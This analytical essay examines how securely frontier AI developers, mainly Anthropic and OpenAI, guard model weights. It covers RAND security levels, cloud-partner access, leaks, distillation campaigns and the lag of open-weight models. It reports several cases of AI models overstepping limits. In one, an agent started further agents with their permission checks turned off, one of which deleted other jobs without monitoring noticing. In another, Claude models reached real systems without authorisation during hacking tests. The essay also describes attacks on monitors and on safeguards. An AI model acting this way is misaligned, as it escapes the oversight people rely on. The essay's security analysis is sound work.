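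Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and so well short of what it would take to stop China. Mehta (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. These measures could slow the companies' research. Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and its own security experts.

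Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security. She thinks they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

The coverage was mostly about China, but Anthropic had already said that its security was not meant to stop states that target it. It matters more whether the companies fully reach SL3. When Anthropic counts its biology classifiers as protection, it assumes that criminals cannot get the weights. A company at SL3 can probably stop them, but one just below SL3 might not, depending on which protections it lacks. For example, a late background check matters much less than a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. The published accounts of the reviews do not identify the missing protections.

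Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider cannot see details such as whether anyone can override the two-person approval rule. But a reviewer without access can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, so the true security level could be lower or higher than the reviews found. Anthropic's best answer would be to publish a rating from a reviewer with access.

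Part of the shortfall may come from a difference in definitions. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover the insiders best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall a little short of SL3.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their internal models, also puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. This is probably an improvement. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, and had concluded that some of the top laboratories had very poor protection against spies. But Gladstone did not use RAND's scale, so nobody can say how much the companies' security has changed.

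### Anthropic's August 2026 security appendix

Anthropic has published more about its weight security than the newspaper's sources did. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the relevant appendix. Anthropic again places sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that combine previously unknown software flaws. It says neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently stop these attackers. Faisal notes that Anthropic also says it is investing heavily to be able to stop them.

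Anthropic is well placed to make this admission about itself, but its statement about other developers is more of an educated guess, because they also keep their security details secret.

The table groups the ten controls listed in the appendix by which step of a theft they make harder. It also includes what an outsider would need to know to judge the controls.

| Step in a theft | Anthropic's controls | What an outsider would need to know |
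|---|---|---|
| Log in as an employee | Physical security keys; approved devices only; a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts; no privileged actions from unapproved network locations | Whether any accounts are exempt, including those that automated programs use |
| Run hostile code and move towards the weights | Approved programs only; a network divided into separate parts | Which machines these rules cover, and how many connections between the parts remain |
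| Open or copy the weights | A second person's approval; limits on where cloud storage can hold data | Whether anyone can override the approval in an emergency |
| Send the weights out | Limits on outgoing data | How long a full copy would take at the current limit |
| Avoid notice throughout | Central monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour | How much activity it covers, and how quickly somebody responds |

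Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats, and the public version does not identify which controls they apply to. A caveat could be minor, such as a few old laptops still waiting for an upgrade, or it could mean that the limit on outgoing data is too loose to stop someone from stealing the weights slowly. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the caveats, since a thief could use a list of exceptions to find weak points. But outsiders can't judge the controls without them, so the public appendix is better evidence of what Anthropic has built than of how well it works.

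Anthropic's accounts of its own mistakes provide some evidence about how well its controls work. In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic was not logging the employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover the agents, so it learned about them from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

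Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Its automated monitoring still does not cover every employee or all AI use on sensitive machines. It checks all of some types of internal traffic but samples as little as 0.02% of others.

The agent was not trying to steal the weights, and it would have had to get past other controls to copy them. But this monitoring might also have missed a thief who took over the same employee's account. Anthropic connects the two problems, listing weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by its own models.

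### Can Anthropic's cloud partners take the weights?

In 2025, a critic started an online debate by arguing that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own ASL-3 standard. Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon, Google and other companies. These companies control the buildings that house the computers and much of the software underneath Anthropic's own, and the chips have to decrypt the weights before using them. Some employees at these companies could therefore probably get a copy of the weights, and their executives could order them to. Google also has a motive, because it competes directly with Anthropic. The standard explicitly covers corporate spies, so the critic concluded that Anthropic was promising protection it did not have.

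Anthropic employees gave two answers. One was that cloud companies' staff and executives count as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excludes. The other was that these people have no authorised access to the weights, so any of them who copied the weights would be breaking the rules and bypassing controls.

The critic found the first answer hard to believe because it seemed to imply that Anthropic would not count it as a security incident if the head of Google DeepMind or Microsoft took Claude's weights home on a personal computer and studied how the model worked. On the second, the critic accepted that permission comes in degrees, and that someone may be allowed to load the weights onto new machines but not to use them freely without logging. But this still left hundreds of people with the opportunity and a motive, many of whom were outside Anthropic and had interests opposed to it.

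The policy's wording favours the critic on who is covered. Version 2.2, which applied at the time, lists "internal employees" among the attackers that Anthropic has to stop, and a footnote divides this group into basic and sophisticated insiders. "Insider" most naturally means someone who works for Anthropic. A Google engineer who takes the weights for Google fits better under corporate espionage, which the policy lists separately. The policy also requires Anthropic to document how a model will meet the standard when it runs in a partner's environment, which would achieve little if everyone who worked for the partner were out of scope.

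The second answer fits the wording better, but cloud staff who lack permission might still try to steal the weights. If they are outsiders without authorised access, Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from them, and the question is whether its controls can do so.

Whether Anthropic meets the security standard is harder to settle. The standard calls for strong protection against most attackers, so Anthropic would not necessarily be in breach if a few exceptionally well-placed engineers could steal the weights. An executive at a company hosting the weights would have to persuade several engineers to steal from a major customer, and they would probably leave logs behind. The company would also risk a huge lawsuit and the loss of its other customers' trust. This makes the theft unlikely, but mostly for legal and commercial reasons, which would matter less to an engineer working secretly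 for someone else.

None of the ten controls in the August appendix uses confidential computing, the obvious technical solution, which seals the decrypted weights inside the chip. The versions RAND reviewed in 2024 would not have stopped a cloud company's technicians anyway, because the technicians can physically reach the chips.

The critic has a good argument that Anthropic must protect the weights from its partners' staff, but has not proved that Anthropic fails to do so. That question remains open even though Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company still promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and still lists corporate spies among the attackers they cover.

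In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment at an outside company had let the models reach the internet. The incidents did not involve weights, but the weak point was again a system that Anthropic relied on and did not run.

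### Known leaks

The best-known leak is of Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023. Meta announced the model that February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Hundreds of people outside Meta could already get a copy, so nobody had to break into the company. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, openly a few months later.

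A similar leak followed in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which can help trace a leak but cannot undo it.

Neither model was dangerous enough for its developer to depend on safeguards, so the leaks did little harm of the kind that concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Both leaks happened because the developer had given the files to outsiders. Today's leading developers do this much less, except with the cloud companies that run their models, so the two cases are a poor guide to how a theft would happen now.

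No confirmed theft of weights was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But outsiders have broken into AI companies' other systems. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In September 2026, participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT, as Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Such programmes pay people to find and report flaws, so this break-in probably left OpenAI safer. It also suggests that outsiders with a good model can find flaws the company has missed.

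### Would anyone know about a theft?

The public learns of a theft only if the company notices an intrusion, works out that the weights were taken, and tells somebody.

Companies often fail to notice security problems. Anthropic learned that contractors had obtained a key to its models only through an outside tip, according to The Next Web. It noticed agents on its sensitive machines only because of the damage they caused, and it took eleven months to correct a setting that had turned off its biology classifiers for outside vendors. A careful thief would leave fewer signs than any of these incidents did, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

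Companies may also keep what they find to themselves. OpenAI told its employees about the messaging breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from The New York Times. Anthropic has recently been more open. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of its Risk Reports, credits the August one with revealing a lot that the company did not have to. But a company that can choose what to disclose might not disclose the theft of its weights, which are its most valuable asset.

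California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by an intelligence service would probably not qualify. The EU's code of practice is stricter. It asks signatories that learn of a serious breach in which someone took the weights to report it within five days to the EU's AI Office, which need not publish the report.

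A simple calculation gives an idea of how little the silence is worth. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading developer's weights, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to about 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If someone put the weights on a public website, the chance of hearing about it might be 90%. Hearing nothing would then lower a 50% estimate that this had happened to about 9%. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has published a frontier developer's weights, but poor evidence that no state has them.

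The starting estimate of the chance of theft should not be very low either. Researchers at Harvard and Berkeley have catalogued more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft of intellectual property between 1995 and 2024, with targets including aircraft designs and chip-making plans. Leading AI models are at least as valuable, and by most accounts their developers are not secure against states. Perhaps no state has tried hard enough yet, since copying a terabyte unnoticed is difficult and competitors can learn a lot from a model's outputs. But many defence contractors have failed to prevent such theft, so it would be odd to conclude that AI companies have prevented it.

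The incentive to break in is also growing. In the week of the Financial Times report, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. Faisal points out that a state could in theory use stolen discoveries to read large amounts of sensitive Western data. A thief who broke in for the discoveries might also look for the weights. The discoveries would be much easier to take than the weights, since a mathematical method can fit in a short document.

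### Who could check?

A company can let others test its security without publishing its weaknesses. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, routinely give the company a detailed list of flaws and can give everyone else a short summary. For weight security, a useful summary would state what class of attacker the testers imitated, what access they started with, how long they had, and whether they reached the weights. It could also give the number of exceptions to each control and the share that the company had since removed. Similarly, the published results of the British tests of hacking ability include the success rate, time and cost of the attacks on a simulated network, but don't explain how to repeat them.

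A company could create a meaningless file of the same size as the weights, protect it in exactly the same way, and ask the testers to get it out of the building, so they would not have to touch the real weights. This would test the limit on outgoing data and the monitoring as well as the locks. It would also keep the number of people with access to the weights small, because each reviewer with access gives a spy another person to bribe or hack.

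It is less clear who should do the testing. Companies already hire security firms, but a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its criticism, and the client usually decides what it may examine and publish. RAND is more independent and wrote the scale, but according to Anthropic it had no access. An intelligence agency knows the most about how states attack and can use classified information, as Rosen suggests, but it could tell the public very little, and foreign customers might not trust its conclusions. It might work best for an agency to help design the attacks and an independent body to publish the result.

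An outside researcher from METR has already done something close to this at Anthropic, spending three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own models' activity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the attempt uncovered several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. Anthropic disclosed publicly that others remained but described them only in the report's unredacted version, partly to keep the details out of search engines and future models' training data.

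METR has also been willing to disagree publicly with a company that gave it confidential material. Anthropic shared non-public information for a review of its February argument about automated research, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. With similar access, a reviewer of weight security could say whether the six hidden caveats undermine the controls without revealing the caveats.

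Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement sets a scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

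This access does not automatically extend to weight security. An ordinary Anthropic employee cannot open the weights or test the company's network by attacking it, so someone with similar access would need separate permission to do either. They could still learn a fair amount by watching how people work, including whether colleagues approve requests without reading them and whether temporary exceptions ever expire. At OpenAI, an evaluator could examine weight security only if the agreed scope included it. All four organisations are better known for studying how models behave than for breaking into networks, so a serious test would probably need a specialist security team alongside them.

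These arrangements are voluntary. In October 2026, OpenAI called on governments to strengthen public institutions so they can test models before release and support independent assessments. If those assessments included attempts to steal the weights, and the developer could not choose the testers or withhold the results, outsiders could judge much better how far to trust a safeguard that depends on the weights not being stolen.

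## Does weight security matter if dangerous capability spreads by other routes?

An attacker who can get similar abilities more easily elsewhere doesn't need to steal a model's weights. If anyone could download an open-weight model that hacked as well as GPT-6 Astra, keeping Astra's weights secure would protect nobody from hackers. OpenAI's classifiers would not help either, because the hackers would use the other model. This objection to weight security therefore applies equally to safeguards.

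Whether weight security matters depends on a model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people would do without it. Suppose attackers would cause 0.1 catastrophes a year with an unguarded copy of a new model, and 0.08 with the best model they can already download. Perfect safeguards and perfect security together could prevent only the difference, 0.02 a year, which replaces U in the two-route formula. The chance of theft still limits the share of that 0.02 that safeguards can remove.

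A developer who argues that free alternatives make a stolen copy of its model harmless must also accept that they make it pointless to refuse the same requests on its own service.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a company acquire some of a rival model's abilities as a customer, by asking that model many questions and training its own model on the answers.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on a large scale. MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies' joint advisory, they had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies called the tactics "aggressive,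 malicious, and targeted" and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them. CyberScoop quotes the agencies describing distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed campaigns against its models by seven Chinese developers. Its counts for five of them add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of these between May and July, and at its peak sent nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request contained an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, because the reasoning is especially useful for training. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

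A developer can also get transcripts without contacting Anthropic. SenseTime bought them from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect the customers' conversations.

These quantities are far more than a distiller needs. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. Alibaba collected about 150 times that many transcripts, even if each contained 100 exchanges.

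Anthropic tries to make the transcripts less useful as well as harder to get. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also shortens the remarks Claude makes between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained base models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against people trying to get around them.

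Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) tried to copy Fable's hacking ability. Anthropic says its cyber safeguards degraded the attempt until Z.ai gave up. Z.ai's staff then turned to another American company's top model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, whose safeguards they judged weaker. The defences protected Fable, but Z.ai still got training data on hacking from the other two models.

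Anthropic also reports that distilling a model's general reasoning can help another model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the transcripts contain little about either subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. If this is right, distillation could help another model gain these abilities even if a classifier blocked every dangerous answer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous, but the finding is plausible because better reasoning tends to improve a model's performance on most tasks.

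### Open-weight models

Distilled abilities spread much further when the company that copied them publishes its own weights, as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai do. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributing part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to distillation. Better defences against distillation might therefore also slow the progress of open-weight models.

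Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this for general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI estimates the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

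| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days on the same date |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
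| Barry | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models fall further behind closed ones every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Mozilla also finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

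These figures probably understate the lead a thief could gain by stealing weights. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Someone who broke into Anthropic or OpenAI might find a model well ahead of anything on the chart.

The lag in biology is less clear. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on why open models matter for biosecurity, uses a general lag of about three months. The April 2026 comparison is probably a better guide, though it covered more than biology. It found that Kimi K2.5's potentially dangerous abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before the comparison.

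Some dangerous hacking capabilities have already spread through an open-weight model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite a US government assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking.

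Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for its security fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from these fixes and built attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. The attacks let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords once a victim loaded a web page. A criminal who wants to do this can use GLM-5.3 and has no reason to steal Claude's weights.

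The two sets of findings can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Barry's figure of a 6 to 7 month lag, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. But a model may be able to do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview and still fail more often or manage only the easier targets.

### Stolen research methods

A thief can also take the knowledge of how to build a model. In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to its work on weights. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Its framework lists 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 for weights, and defines five security levels matched to the same five classes of attacker.

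Insights are harder to guard because they may be spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and researchers' memories. Someone can pass one on in a short conversation or pick it up from a screen, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect them.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what their work requires. At the lower levels this is ordinary good practice. At the third level, companies formally classify their insights and separate the networks that hold them. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years and need government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights justify this level of protection.

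Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data, engineers and months of training to turn it into a working model, which rules out nearly everyone the biology classifiers are meant to stop. For a state or a rival developer with enough chips, though, a good method might be worth more than the weights, because it would improve every model trained afterwards. The theft of methods therefore weakens the case for weight security most where the concern is a developer's lead over its rivals, and much less where the concern is a small group that wants to make a weapon.

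### Contractors with access

Some people have access to an unguarded model through their job. The largest known case is an eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, during which about 50,000 outside contractors had some 133 million exchanges with its models. The lapse happened because a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests.

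According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no record of flags, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people are paid to try harmful requests, and the remaining 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

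That is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about someone who took the job to misuse the model. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, and that their requests would have looked like everyone else's. The figures imply 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If staff drew the 30 they read from these, and an impostor had written five of the 378, there was only about a one in three chance that staff read any of the five.

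In the other failure, a few contractors obtained a key in April that gave them access to Mythos Preview for two weeks. This involved fewer people but a stronger model, which Anthropic was deliberately withholding from the public. The model was running without its biology classifiers during those two weeks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that bioweapons work was unlikely and would worry far more that the contractors used the model for distillation.

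In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it revised that earlier rating to low, even though it had found no clear misuse and thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real danger. Its first reason was that the February assessment had not considered the contractor platforms, which left its argument incomplete whether or not anyone had exploited the gap. Its second was that a failure of this size, unnoticed for so long, suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The second reason is more important because fixing the setting does not address the possibility of other unknown issues.

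This evidence only partly supports the objection. Far more people are known to have had unguarded access to Anthropic's models through their work than through theft. But Anthropic could restore the classifiers and cancel the key, and the contractors could not retrain the models or take copies with them.

### What a stolen copy adds

Stealing the weights gives a thief the whole current model at once, while distillation produces only a partial imitation of what the developer lets customers use. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public, and nobody outside the company can query Model 2. A thief who stole the weights could use all of these models, as well as the hacking ability that Fable's safeguards kept from Z.ai.

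The White House has also described the results of distillation cautiously. In April 2026, a White House official said distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A model trained on another's answers may do well on familiar tests but worse on long, unfamiliar work. This weakness would matter in a cyberattack or a weapons project, but Anthropic's research on distillation suggests that nobody should rely on it.

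A lag of a few months can also mean a very large difference in ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra only months apart, but in the British tests on a hardened network, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every run that finished. An attacker who stole Astra could start this kind of work immediately instead of having to wait for an open-weight model as good.

The lag before an equally capable open-weight model appears limits how long a theft matters. If a leak gives attackers an unguarded model that would cause an expected 0.1 catastrophes a year, and an open-weight equivalent appears six months later, the leak accounts for about 0.05 expected catastrophes. If no equivalent appeared for three years, the leak would account for 0.3. A developer that assumes a three-year lag when the actual lag is six months will overstate the benefit of weight security by a factor of six,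 and the benefit of its safeguards by about as much.

After the six months, however, the risk is 0.1 a year whatever the developer does, unless defenders have used the time to make attacks harder. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders given Mythos Preview in Anthropic's limited release found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A theft of the model's weights in April could have taken away that head start.

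As the Firefox tests show, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so defenders' head start helps much less if users wait weeks for the update. A software company can sometimes ship a fix within days, but developing a vaccine or getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders takes much longer than a four-month lag. Delay therefore gives less protection in biology, although it still postpones the danger.

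The objection is also weaker when a leak elsewhere is possible but has not yet happened. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance of a public leak in a year. Each could say that its own security hardly matters because attackers could steal from the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 14%. If one company made its weights completely secure, this would fall to just under 10%. That reduction is about nine-tenths of what the company would achieve if it were the only one with such a model. The reduction would be smaller if a thief moved on to the next company, as Z.ai did when it gave up on Fable.

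Marginal risk is also a poor standard on its own, because every developer can excuse its own contribution by pointing to the others while the total risk rises. Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's practice of reporting both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to what other developers' models already pose. The absolute figure shows how worried the public should be, while the marginal figure is more useful for deciding how much to spend on guarding a particular set of weights.

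The objection that weight security matters little once capability spreads by other routes holds for Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. By April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, strip its refusals for under $500, and have a model whose dangerous abilities resembled those of the later Opus 4.5. If that comparison holds for biology, a thief who wanted a biological weapon would gain almost nothing from Opus 4. The objection fails for Astra's hacking abilities and for any unreleased model that is well ahead of the open ones. A company with limited security staff should therefore assign them to protect its newest weights, including those still in training, and can worry less about a model once an equally capable one is free to download.
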